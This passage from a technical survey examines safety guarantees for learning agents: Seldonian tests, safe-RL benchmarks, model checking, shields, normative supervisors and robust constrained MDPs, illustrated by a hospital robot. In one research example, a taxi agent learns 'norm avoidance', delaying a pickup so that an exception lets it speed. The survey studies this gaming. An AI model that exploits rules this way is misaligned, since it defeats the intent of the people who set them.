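Student's t-test usually gives a smaller margin because it uses the observed spread of the costs. If ten of the 1,000 runs have a cost of 10 and the rest have none, the t-test bound is about 0.15. But the t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong for rare, large costs. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of causing a cost of 10, and otherwise causes none, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test runs will all have zero cost. The observed average and spread are then both zero, so the upper bound is also zero, below the true average of 0.01. The bound is therefore wrong at least 37% of the time, rather than the intended maximum of 5%. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms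 that rely on reasonable but false assumptions "quasi-Seldonian".

One experiment tested a Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A policy determined how much insulin to inject before a meal, and the algorithm had to avoid making low blood sugar more prevalent than under the current policy. The data came from days under the current policy, so nobody had to follow an untested one. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that broke this rule, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often increased low blood sugar, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian guarantee is relative to the current policy, so if that policy were dangerous, an equally dangerous one would satisfy it.

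Thomas and colleagues also state that their framework does not give machines a notion of morality or prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Someone still has to define g, much as someone has to rank the concerns in an ethical policy.

### The cost of rare events

The acceptable rate of a grave violation, such as a death, may be so low that testers expect to see none. If a policy causes a violation with probability p in each run, n independent runs contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is about 3/n for large n. For the 59 deliveries without a violation, the bound is therefore about 3/59, or 0.05.

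To show that violations occur in at most one run in a million, testers therefore need about three million runs without a violation. A robot that makes one delivery a night would take more than 8,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 identical robots would take about eight. If the testers' method allows for one violation and one occurs, they need about 4.7 million runs. If the engineers retrain the robot in response, the testers must restart the count because the policy has changed.

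Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool here because its margin does not shrink when the observed violation rate is low. With no violations, it would require about 1.5 trillion runs to establish the same bound. Even the better calculation requires more runs than most developers can perform outside a simulator. Model checking an agent's choices avoids this problem because it covers rare and common inputs alike.

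### How trained agents have performed

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained agents follow ranked norms in 98 grid-world dilemmas based on the trolley problem. An agent earns points for reaching a goal, and a separate moral cost records its violations. A "morality chain" ranks the norms, much as an ethical policy ranks concerns.

In one scenario, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards three people, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five. One chain ranks avoiding personal harm, such as pushing someone, above minimising deaths. Each norm has a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average, with a weight of 200 for avoiding personal harm and 1 for minimising deaths. Diverting the trolley then scores 0.997, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. These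 scores are consistent with the ranking, but the scores for three deaths and five deaths differ by only 0.002.

The researchers trained agents by four methods and compared them with random actions. These are four of the 14 combinations of scenario and chain that they report:

| Scenario and highest norm | Fixed penalty | CPO | Lagrangian | Reward only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch; avoid personal harm | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.467 |
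| Push or switch, with self-sacrifice; avoid personal harm | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |
| Standard switch; minimise harm to humans | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Switch7, a complex variant; minimise harm to humans | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |

The fixed penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the moral cost from the reward, did best in all 14. CPO beat random actions in 12, but the Lagrangian method did so in only one. If the first row used the weights of 200 and 1, even the best agent in that row pushed someone in 6% or 7% of runs.

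The comparison is somewhat unfair to the constrained methods. They train agents to keep the cost below a threshold, with no reward for reducing it further, whereas a fixed penalty always rewards a reduction. A low score therefore does not prove that an agent exceeded its own limit, but it does show that a method designed for constraints can produce agents that neglect the most important norm.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, measuring costs against a stated budget. It trained each agent for 500 million steps and usually repeated the training with ten random seeds. No method was best on every task, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. Results also vary widely for agents trained on recorded data. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports average costs from 0.58 to 4.31 for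 six methods on one navigation task.

CRAX counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test runs is below 25. This is a much weaker requirement than a Seldonian test because it includes no margin for chance. If a run could cost anything from 0 to 250, Hoeffding's margin for 128 runs would be about 27, so even a policy with no observed cost would fail the Seldonian test. An average also doesn't show how often individual runs go wrong. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which sets the cost limit to zero, therefore also reports the probability of safety and marks results below 50%.

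*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian test to language models. During training, the researchers add a margin to the average cost of the model's answers, which makes the limit stricter. They then use held-out prompts to compute a t-test bound on the average cost, and return the model only if it passes the test.

The main check of the guarantee used 30 trials with a small model and allowed a failure probability of 10%. Every model passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 30 independent trials put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, just enough to support the claim. However, the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent.

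The researchers also compared their method with Safe RLHF at five limits on the average cost, running one trial at each limit. Both methods met the three loosest limits, but only the researchers' method met the two strictest. GPT-4 then compared the harmlessness of the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated the researchers' method better in 46 cases and Safe RLHF better in 29, with 25 ties. A gap of this size is close to what chance could produce.

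The guarantee applies to an average measured by a learned cost model, so very cautious answers can still offset harmful ones. Like the t-test, it is also weak at handling rare events. In the comparison at five limits, the researchers reserved 4,000 prompts for the safety test. If a model gave dangerous answers only to a kind of prompt that appeared once in 10,000, the test set would have a 67% chance of containing none.

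## Formal checks and run-time restrictions on agents that learn

Trials alone would take millions of runs to show that a violation is very rare. Engineers who know how often each part of a system fails can calculate the probability of a violation instead. If a robot has two sensors that fail independently, and each misses a sleeping patient once in a thousand deliveries, both will miss the patient once in a million deliveries. Probabilistic model checking does this kind of calculation for systems with too many possible sequences of events to work through by hand.

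### Calculating the probability of a violation

The engineer gives the checker a model with its transition probabilities and a property written in a temporal logic such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula sets a limit on the probability of an event over time. For example, P≥0.95(G ¬waking), where G means the same as □ in the earlier formulas, requires a probability of at least 0.95 that a run never contains a waking. The checker calculates the actual probability and either compares it with the limit or just reports it.

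Suppose the hospital robot has to open a door beside a sleeping patient. On each attempt, the door opens quietly with probability 0.7, bangs and wakes the patient with probability 0.1, or sticks with probability 0.2, in which case the robot tries again. The number of attempts has no upper limit, so the checker cannot list all the runs. Instead, it sets up an equation for the unknown probability x of a waking:

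x = 0.1 + 0.2x.

Each attempt wakes the patient with probability 0.1, ends quietly with probability 0.7, or returns the robot to its starting state with probability 0.2. The probability x that the robot eventually wakes the patient therefore satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.2x, which gives x = 0.125. A larger model has one such equation for every state from which waking the patient is neither certain nor impossible, and the checker solves them together.

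In an MDP the answer depends on the policy. The checker can calculate it for one policy, or find the highest and lowest values over all policies. If the robot could also take a quiet route around the door, the highest value would be 0.125 and the lowest 0. The highest value is useful for agents that learn, because it is an upper bound for any policy that training might produce. It may also be very pessimistic, since some possible policies are terrible.

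The method also works for BDI agents. Dennis and colleagues, for example, used it to obtain the figure of 0.71875 for the second human on the grid.

### One aircraft and three model checkers

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried an ordinary model checker, a probabilistic one and one for BDI agents on the same task. They wrote three versions of a controller for an unmanned aircraft and checked each against three of the Rules of the Air:

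- If another aircraft approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision, turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- Do not taxi without permission from air traffic control.

| Checker | Controller | Result | Time per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Fixed reactions to messages | All three rules hold in every run | Milliseconds |
| PRISM | The same, with probabilities | All three hold with probability 1 if the sensor is perfect; the head-on rule holds with probability 0.867 if the sensor is 95% accurate | Milliseconds |
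| AJPF | BDI agent in Gwendolen with 36 plans | The agent's beliefs about its own actions comply with the rules | Minutes to hours |

In the SPIN version, the sensor and navigation units can send alerts at any time, so the checker examines every order in which they might arrive. The proof does not cover cases where the sensor fails to report an aircraft.

PRISM can model such failures. When the researchers made the sensor miss one approaching aircraft in twenty, the probability of a correct response throughout a run fell to 0.867. This is lower than 0.95 probably because a run can contain several approaches. The probability of responding correctly to every approach is 0.95², or about 0.90, with two approaches and about 0.86 with three. Webster and colleagues note that aircraft certification often requires figures of this kind. For example, a single potentially catastrophic failure may occur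 at most once in 10⁹ flying hours.

The AJPF version is slower to check but can represent more sophisticated decisions. To test the method, the researchers planted a fault so that the agent no longer prioritized avoiding a collision over navigation. With this fault, the agent would turn right to avoid the other aircraft and then immediately turn left to correct its course. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on rule.

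The researchers then gave the agent some of a pilot's judgement. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, the agent concludes that it is about to turn left and turns left as well, because a right turn would make a collision more likely. Turning left breaks the head-on rule as written, so they replaced the rule's formula with three, for an oncoming aircraft that intends to turn left, one that intends to turn right and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three.

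The printed AJPF formula for taxiing contains a stray negation. It requires that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it does not believe it has clearance, which is the opposite of the rule. The SPIN formula is correct, so this is probably a misprint, but a checker would have accepted either formula. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the conference version of the study, describes an agent with 44 plans. It adds that showing the agent's decisions conform to the Rules of the Air provides only part of the evidence needed for certification.

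### Building a shield

These checks apply to finished controllers. A learning agent's policy changes with each round of training, so engineers would have to repeat the check every time. A proof about the final policy also would not protect anyone during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead restrict the learner's actions with a shield generated automatically from a rule in temporal logic.

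Suppose the hospital robot has to drive through a narrow passage past a fire exit. It cannot reverse, and a trolley may be standing just beyond the exit. The hospital's rule is that the robot must not block the exit for more than two steps in a row. Engineers can build a shield for this rule in four stages:

1. They write the rule as an automaton, a simple machine whose state records whatever the rule needs to remember. Here it counts the robot's consecutive steps at the exit: 0, 1, 2 or "violated", which is permanent.
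2. They write an abstract model of the surroundings and combine it with the automaton. In the model, the robot is before the exit, at it or past it, and the space beyond is free or occupied. A trolley may stay for any length of time. Porters may park one in front of a waiting robot but never in front of a moving one. A combined state might be "at the exit, trolley ahead, one step so far".
3. They find the states from which the robot can keep to the rule whatever the surroundings do. Software starts with the violated states and works backwards, marking a state as unsafe if every available action could lead to an unsafe state. It stops when it finds no more.
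4. In each remaining state, the shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state.

A robot at the exit with a trolley ahead is stuck until the trolley moves, so this state is unsafe even on the first step. The shield therefore keeps the robot from driving up to the exit while a trolley stands beyond it. It also keeps the robot from pausing at the exit when the way is free, because a trolley could arrive during the pause. The shield thus allows only one step at the exit, although the rule allows two.

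If the starting state is unsafe, no shield can enforce the rule. Otherwise the robot always has at least one permitted action, and within the model it never breaks the rule. This guarantee is exhaustive and covers both training and later use, whereas a budget for average violations allows some violations.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the second method. Both methods require only the rule, the abstract model and the inputs and outputs the shield observes, so engineers can use them with a neural network that nobody can interpret.

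Alshiekh and colleagues report that shielding also improved learning performance in most of their experiments. They consider the need for an approximate model the main drawback but argue that it is unavoidable. If the permitted actions depend on the state, the shield needs some information about which actions are unsafe in which states. The guarantee depends on this information being correct, so it would fail if a porter parked a trolley in front of a moving robot.

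A shield that only prevents violations would let the robot wait in front of the exit forever. Requirements that something eventually happens, such as the robot making its delivery or the smart home responding to a fire, are called liveness requirements. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about shields that preserve these requirements when engineers have to change the specification.

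### Thresholds in place of certainty

A strict shield treats a one-in-a-million event like any other possibility. If the model allowed for porters who very occasionally park in front of a moving robot, driving up to the exit would always be unsafe, and the robot would never deliver anything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues addressed problems that involve chance in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). A probabilistic shield uses an MDP to calculate the highest probability of staying safe after each action, and blocks actions for which this probability is too low.

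Suppose a trolley leaves with probability 0.6 in each step. If the robot drives up to the exit while a trolley stands beyond it, the robot will break the rule only when the trolley stays for two more steps, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. Driving up to the exit is therefore safe with probability 0.84, so a shield allows it at a threshold of 0.8 but blocks it at 0.9.

A threshold for each action does not limit the risk over a longer period. If the robot meets a trolley on ten nights and drives up to the exit each time, each decision passes the test, but the probability that it keeps to the rule on all ten nights is 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.17. Engineers who want to limit the risk for a whole year must set a much stricter threshold or track the risk the robot has already taken.

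The calculation also takes a lot of computing when there are many states. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) proposes doing it while the agent runs, which avoids preparing an answer for every state in advance.

### Supervisors that reason about norms

An automaton can represent a rule about steps at a fire exit well, but many legal and ethical norms have exceptions and can conflict. Neufeld and colleagues (2021) developed a normative supervisor to handle such norms. According to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), the supervisor represents the norms and the current state in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Defeasible rules, such as "birds usually fly", hold in typical cases but can give way to other rules in exceptional ones.

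At each step, the supervisor translates the agent's situation into logical facts, and a theorem prover called SPINdle derives which available actions comply with the norms. The agent then chooses the compliant action with the highest expected reward. If no action complies, the supervisor picks the least bad one. A strict shield cannot do this, because it treats all violations as equally unacceptable.

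The researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for extra points, so a rule against eating them conflicts with the reward. "Vegan" Pac-Man may not eat any ghost, and "vegetarian" Pac-Man may not eat the blue one.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* repeats these tests with a different supervisor, based on answer set programming. A weak constraint is a rule that a solution may break for a penalty, and the solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. The same calculation therefore finds a compliant action if there is one and a least bad action if there is not. The paper compares the two supervisors over 1,000 test games that started from the same position, using an agent trained on 250 games.

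The norm in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) is more abstract. Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent at all times, in a miniature game with one ghost worth 200 points. Under one rule, eating a person is not benevolent, and other rules specify what eating the ghost involves. The supervisor has to derive the prohibition on eating the ghost from the general duty and these rules.

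Unlike a shield, the original supervisor does not look ahead. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Alcaraz points out that an action may comply now but later make a violation unavoidable. For example, Pac-Man might make a series of permitted moves into a dead end and then have no way out except through a ghost. If no action complies, the agent also has not been trained to judge which violation would have the least serious consequences, because it has learned to predict only rewards.

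### A judge that trains the agent

In Alcaraz's own system, the reasoning about norms happens during training. After each action, a component called the judge combines arguments from models of several stakeholders to decide whether the result violates any norm. It then sends the agent a signal of −1 for each violation.

In the main example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road, where stopping is normally forbidden. The taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis are an exception. The law enforcement model contains the counterargument that there is a parking spot nearby. No other argument defeats this counterargument, so the exception fails, the prohibition applies and the judge records a violation.

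For each action in each state, the agent learns two estimates, the future reward and the future number of violations. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest reward among them. With a passenger waiting and a speed limit of 50 km/h, Alcaraz gives these illustrative values:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
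| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h to the parking spot. If violations were penalized by subtracting from the reward, a large enough reward would still allow one. The agent instead estimates reward and violations separately, so no reward can compensate for an extra violation. Because the violation estimate includes future violations, the agent can also accept one now to avoid several later, which the original supervisor could not do.

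Alcaraz tested this on a ten-by-ten grid in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi scored 77, compared with a maximum of 79 for any policy without violations. In a variant with no penalty for delay before the pickup, it scored the maximum of 140.5 without violations. It also learned to exploit an exception to the speed limit, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. The exception applies to late taxis, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, so the taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger and then drove fast.

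These results are measurements in small environments, and the thesis lists formal guarantees as future work. If the estimates were exact and some policy had zero expected violations, the agent would commit none, since a count of violations cannot be negative. But the estimates are learned and may be inexact, and during training the taxi also took random actions at least 10% of the time, whether or not they broke a norm.

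Alcaraz also proposes a more lenient version that treats actions as equal if their expected violations differ by no more than a set margin. With a margin of one violation, the taxi cut across the pavement to earn more. The margin applies to each decision, so it does not by itself limit the total number of violations in a run. The threshold in a probabilistic shield has much the same limitation.

### Improving a policy under an obligation

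Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, place a probabilistic obligation on the whole run. Their formulas state that an agent ought to see to it that some PCTL property holds. One example is

P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal),

where U means "until". The agent must reach the goal without first entering the hazard, with probability at least 0.85. Among the policies that satisfy the formula, the algorithm looks for one with a high reward.

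The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through each state in turn. For each available action, it calculates the probability of satisfying the property if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy. It discards actions whose probability is below the threshold and switches to the most rewarding of the rest if this improves the policy. It stops when no such switch improves the policy. The calculation uses the transition probabilities, so the engineer has to know or estimate them first, even though the paper's title mentions reinforcement learning.

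Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that this procedure always ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and is locally optimal, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. The proof that the formula continues to hold seems to have a gap, because the obligation concerns the probability from the start of the run, but the algorithm applies the threshold in whichever state it is changing.

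Suppose the first step leads to the hazard with probability 0.1 and to a second state with probability 0.9. From the second state, the current action always reaches the goal, so the policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. Another action there earns more reward but reaches the goal with probability 0.86 and otherwise enters the hazard. The algorithm accepts this action because 0.86 is above the required 0.85. But the probability of success from the start is now 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77, so the policy breaks the obligation. Recalculating the probability from the start before accepting each change would prevent this.

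The experiments used two MDPs, with four and six states, small enough for the researchers to find the best policy by trying every one. On the smaller MDP, the algorithm found the best policy for both formulas tested. On the larger one, with a formula that required only reaching a target, it stopped at a policy that satisfied the formula but had a value of 26.0, when the best was 78.7. Random changes helped it move past such suboptimal policies. For the formula with the hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy, which reaches the goal safely with probability 0.9.

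The algorithm considers only deterministic policies, which can reduce the reward, as with the hospital robot's budget. It also does not yet handle conflicts between norms, which are the main reason for using a normative supervisor.

### Restrictions and the learner's own aims

A shield can keep an agent from breaking a rule without changing what the agent is trying to maximise. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object that methods encoding duties as constraints or shields "do not cultivate lasting habits". They want agents to acquire stable dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when incentives or partners change. They propose testing for these dispositions by changing the incentives and checking whether the behaviour continues.

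The objection is correct about some shields. If the robot at the fire exit can choose only from a list of permitted actions, it never drives up to the exit with a trolley ahead, so it gets no evidence that doing so is bad. If the hospital later removed the shield, the robot's estimate of that action would still depend on its initial settings or on guesses from similar situations, and it might drive up to the exit on the first night.

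Engineers can reduce this problem by penalising the learner whenever the shield intervenes, or by training it to predict violations. Alcaraz's taxi no longer needs the stakeholders' models after training, because its policy takes their norms into account. But the taxi that waits until evening shows that an agent can learn to comply with norms and still defeat their purpose. A shield that enforced the same speed limit with the same exception would also have let it wait.

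A defender of shields can reply that their guarantee holds whatever the learner is trying to maximise, so nobody has to find out what it has learned. To rely on a disposition instead, the hospital would need evidence that it holds in rare situations, which is hard to get from trials. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves keep a hard filter in their proposed architecture, a "deontic guard" that enforces the non-negotiable constraints before the system chooses between a policy based on virtues and one based on outcomes. They present this as a conceptual framework and have not tested it.

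A shield is the better choice for the fire exit because the hospital can write down both the rule and a model of the passage. It would help less with the taxi, because someone would first have to realise that the taxi might wait until evening so that it could speed.

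## When the model is wrong or conditions change

The shield at the fire exit depends on a model in which porters never park a trolley in front of a moving robot. All the other guarantees described so far also depend on a model or data, but on different features, so a mistake that invalidates one guarantee can leave another intact.

A model can be wrong in three ways:

- It can contain wrong probabilities. For example, the corridor might wake a patient on 40% of trips instead of 20%.
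- It can have missing transitions, so that something happens which the model rules out, such as a patient waking beside the longer route.
- The frequencies of situations can change while every transition probability stays correct. For example, the ward might fill up, so that the robot passes sleeping patients on most nights.

An exhaustive guarantee depends only on which transitions are possible, so changing a transition's probability from 0.9 to 0.000001 leaves the proof valid. But if the model omits a transition that can occur, the proof can be void, because the checker never examined the runs that contain it.

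Engineers can reduce this danger by including doubtful transitions in the model. If a property holds in every run of a model with too many transitions, it also holds in the real runs, which are a subset of the model's runs. But the checker may also report failures that could never happen. For example, the first check of whether the governor with Asimov's laws always selects a task failed because the model allowed comparisons that no real set of distances could produce.

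All three faults affect probabilities and averages, but a small error in the model usually produces only a small error in the result. Over a long run, however, small errors accumulate.

### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the true one. How far can the model's probability of a violation within 500 steps be from the true probability?

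Imagine two robots with the same policy, one moving according to the model and the other according to the true probabilities. They start in the same state and choose the same action. If two distributions are within 0.001 of each other, it is possible to draw one outcome from each so that the outcomes match with probability at least 0.999. The robots then reach the same next state with at least that probability, and the argument repeats. The probability that they stay together for all 500 steps is at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. One robot can commit a violation that the other does not only if they have separated, so

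|P(violation in reality) − P(violation in the model)| ≤ 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Small errors in a model's transition probabilities can make the calculated probability of a violation much too low. If the model treats violations as impossible but they have a probability of 0.001 per step in reality, the calculated probability of at least one violation in 500 steps is 0 and the true one is 0.39. If the model allows violations but gives them a probability of 0.001 per step instead of the true 0.002, the calculated probability is 0.39 and the true one is 0.63.

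The average number of violations per run can change more than the probability can, because one early error may lead to many violations. If every step can contain a violation, the same argument allows the average to rise by up to 107. To keep the error in the probability below 0.01 over 500 steps, engineers would need to know each step's distribution to within about 0.00002.

### The hospital robot under each fault

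With a budget of 0.05 wakings per run, the constrained policy takes the corridor in a quarter of its runs. The rule-based agent always takes the longer route. Their average wakings per run are:

| True situation | Rule-based agent | Constrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 0 | 0.05 |
| Corridor wakes someone with probability 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Longer route wakes someone with probability 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0575 |

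If the corridor is twice as risky as the engineers estimated, the constrained policy wakes twice as many patients as its budget allows. The rule-based agent is unaffected because it never used their estimate.

If the longer route causes an average of 0.01 wakings per run instead of none, the constrained policy averages 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0575, which is 15% over budget. With a safety margin, a policy that aimed for 0.04 wakings would take the corridor in 20% of runs and average 0.048, which is within budget.

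The rule-based agent's choice is still correct according to its annotations, which list no concern for the longer route. But the claim that it never wakes anyone is now false, and no margin could have kept it true. Even with this guarantee broken, the agent wakes one patient per hundred deliveries, fewer than the five that the constrained policy wakes when its model is perfect.

Correcting the annotation could make the rule-based agent worse. Both routes would then carry the annotation "wakes a patient", so the agent would treat them as equally ethical and might take the corridor, where it would wake someone on one trip in five. To avoid this, someone has to judge how probable a harm must be to include it in the annotation, even though the proof contains no probabilities. The constrained MDP can use the new figure directly. It would reduce the robot's use of the corridor from 25% to 21% of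 runs, which brings the average back to 0.05.

A change in how often the ward is occupied can raise the average number of wakings even if every transition probability is still correct. In the version of the example where the ward is empty on half of all nights, the best policy takes the corridor on every empty night and on half the occupied ones, which averages 0.05 wakings a night. If the ward becomes occupied on 90% of nights, the same policy averages 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09.

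*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies this fault on its own. A policy's expected total of reward or violations is the average of its expected totals from each starting state, weighted by how likely each state is. For the robot, these totals are 0 wakings on an empty night and 0.1 on an occupied one, so engineers can calculate the average for any mix of nights without solving the problem again. The average can never exceed 0.1.

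A policy can also become too cautious if the mix changes. Tercan and Ozay show how to bound the reward it loses by reusing the penalty per violation from the original solution. The robot's penalty was 20 points per waking. With this penalty, an empty night is worth 10 points and an occupied one 6, and the budget adds 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the ward is occupied on only 10% of nights, no policy within the budget can average more than 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 1 = 10.6 points. The old policy averages 9.8, so it loses at most 0.8. The true loss is only 0.2, because the best possible score is 10, but the engineers can tell from the bound, without further optimisation, that replanning would gain them little.

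The robot could instead keep to the budget on each kind of night separately, taking the corridor on every empty night and on a quarter of the occupied ones. It would then stay within 0.05 however many nights were occupied. With half the nights occupied, it would score 8.5 instead of 9. Tercan and Ozay note that this requires solving a separate problem for each starting state, which is impractical when there are many.

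### Planning for a range of models

Engineers who are unsure of the transition probabilities can use an interval MDP, which gives each one a lower and an upper limit. Software then calculates the result for the worst values within these limits.

The door bangs and wakes the patient with probability 0.1 or sticks with probability 0.2, but the engineers may know only that the first probability is between 0.08 and 0.12 and the second is between 0.15 and 0.25. In the worst case, the probability x of waking the patient satisfies x = 0.12 + 0.25x, so x = 0.16. In the best case, it is about 0.09. The probability of waking the patient is guaranteed to be at most 0.16 as long as the true probabilities are within their ranges.

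Ranges also help with limited data. The robot that woke someone on only 14 of 100 corridor trips underestimated the risk and went over its budget. The 95% upper confidence bound on that risk, from the same data, is about 0.21. If the robot plans with this bound, it takes the corridor in 24% of runs and averages 0.048 wakings, just within the budget. But the bound doesn't account for changes after the data was collected. If new flooring raises the true risk to 0.4, the average rises to 0.095. A robot that planned for 0.4 from the start would take the corridor in one run out of eight and score 6.5 instead of 7.

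Interval MDPs are a simple case of robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities may come from any model in a stated set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's value as its expected total reward under the worst model in the set. In the constrained version, the policy must also stay within each limit under the worst model for that limit.

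Most methods assume that the errors in different states are independent, so the worst values can all occur together. This may be too pessimistic. For example, if damp weather makes one door stick and dry weather makes another bang, the two problems never happen on the same night, but the calculation allows for both at once. Ma and colleagues mention later work that relaxes the independence assumption.

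The choice of set also determines whether a robust policy is protected against missing transitions. If the range for a transition's probability is 0 to 0, the transition stays impossible. Ma and colleagues use sets that contain every model within a certain distance of the original, so a transition with probability 0 in the original can occur with a small probability. This covers unexpected moves between known states, but not states that nobody included, such as a flooded corridor.

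Worst-case planning causes a problem for the Lagrangian method, which penalizes violations. Ma and colleagues prove that with a set of models, the value this method calculates can differ from the value of the best policy that meets the limits. In their example, an agent earns a point for each step it spends at home, but it must also visit a second state often enough. When it tries to leave home, it succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. A probability of 0.75 is the worst case for points and 0.25 is the worst case for visits, so no single model is the worst for both.

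Ma and colleagues illustrate this difference with a requirement that cannot be met. The visits must have a discounted total of 1, but with their discount factor of 0.5 no policy can guarantee more than 0.22. With a requirement of 0.1, their formulas give 1.727 for the best policy and 1.755 for the Lagrangian method, so there is a difference, but it is small. The agent could reach the higher figure by tossing a coin once at the start to decide whether it will always try to leave or never try, but the theorem considers only policies that choose afresh at each step. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have proved there is no difference for another set of policies, and that the Lagrangian method may still find the best policy when there is a difference.

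Their own algorithm, RRPO, uses no penalty weight. It repeatedly estimates the worst-case value of each constraint. If the policy misses a limit by more than a set tolerance, RRPO updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise it updates the policy to increase the reward, and it keeps the best policy found so far that meets all the limits. A theorem bounds how far this policy can fall short of the best reward and how far it can miss a limit. Part of each bound shrinks with more training. The other part grows with the largest distance between two models in the set, and more training does not remove it, so the guarantee is weaker when engineers are less sure of their model. An earlier version of the paper omitted this second part, and the researchers corrected it after a public discussion with reviewers.

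In one experiment, Ma and colleagues trained agents on a four-by-six grid where every move went as intended, then tested them with moves that could slip. Each agent had to reach a target while keeping its expected cost below 0.2, where hitting a brown block or the edge of the grid counted as a cost. RRPO learned a longer path that stays safe when the agent slips. CRPO, a similar method that plans only for the training dynamics, learned the shortest path, which is unsafe when the agent slips.

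In a second task, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, and the researchers tested it with gravity raised from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both methods had learned to reach the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO had a much lower cost under stronger gravity. The researchers describe the disturbances in both tasks as worst cases, so the results provide little evidence about larger ones.

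In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda (2025) train the policy against an adversary that adjusts the transition probabilities within the set to do as much damage as possible. They assume that for every model in the set, some policy meets all the limits with some margin. In tests on dynamics from the set, their algorithm achieved a better penalised return than comparable methods, both on average and in the worst case. Penalised return combines reward and violations in one number, so a better score does not prove that a policy kept within its limits.

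### Checking a proof's assumptions during operation

A run-time monitor checks whether the assumptions of a proof still hold while the system is in use. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues built one for a BDI agent that controls a car's speed (*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, 2018). The agent receives information on whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating.

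Without assumptions, a model checker has to try all 16 combinations of these at every step. The researchers assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at once, and that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. This leaves ten combinations. The longer version of the paper, *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), reports that the assumptions reduced the check from 4,906 states and about half an hour to 1,677 states and about eight minutes. The property being checked was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe that it is safe or that it is braking.

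The original agent satisfied this property with or without the assumptions. The researchers then changed the program so it could no longer override the driver. The new agent satisfied the property only if the driver never accelerated in unsafe conditions. In a motorway simulator, they could make the new agent's car crash by accelerating in such conditions.

To detect such cases, Ferrando and colleagues write their assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events can occur. Software generates both the model for the proof and the monitor from this formula, so the monitor checks the same assumptions the proof used. In the simulator, the monitor reported an error as soon as the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions.

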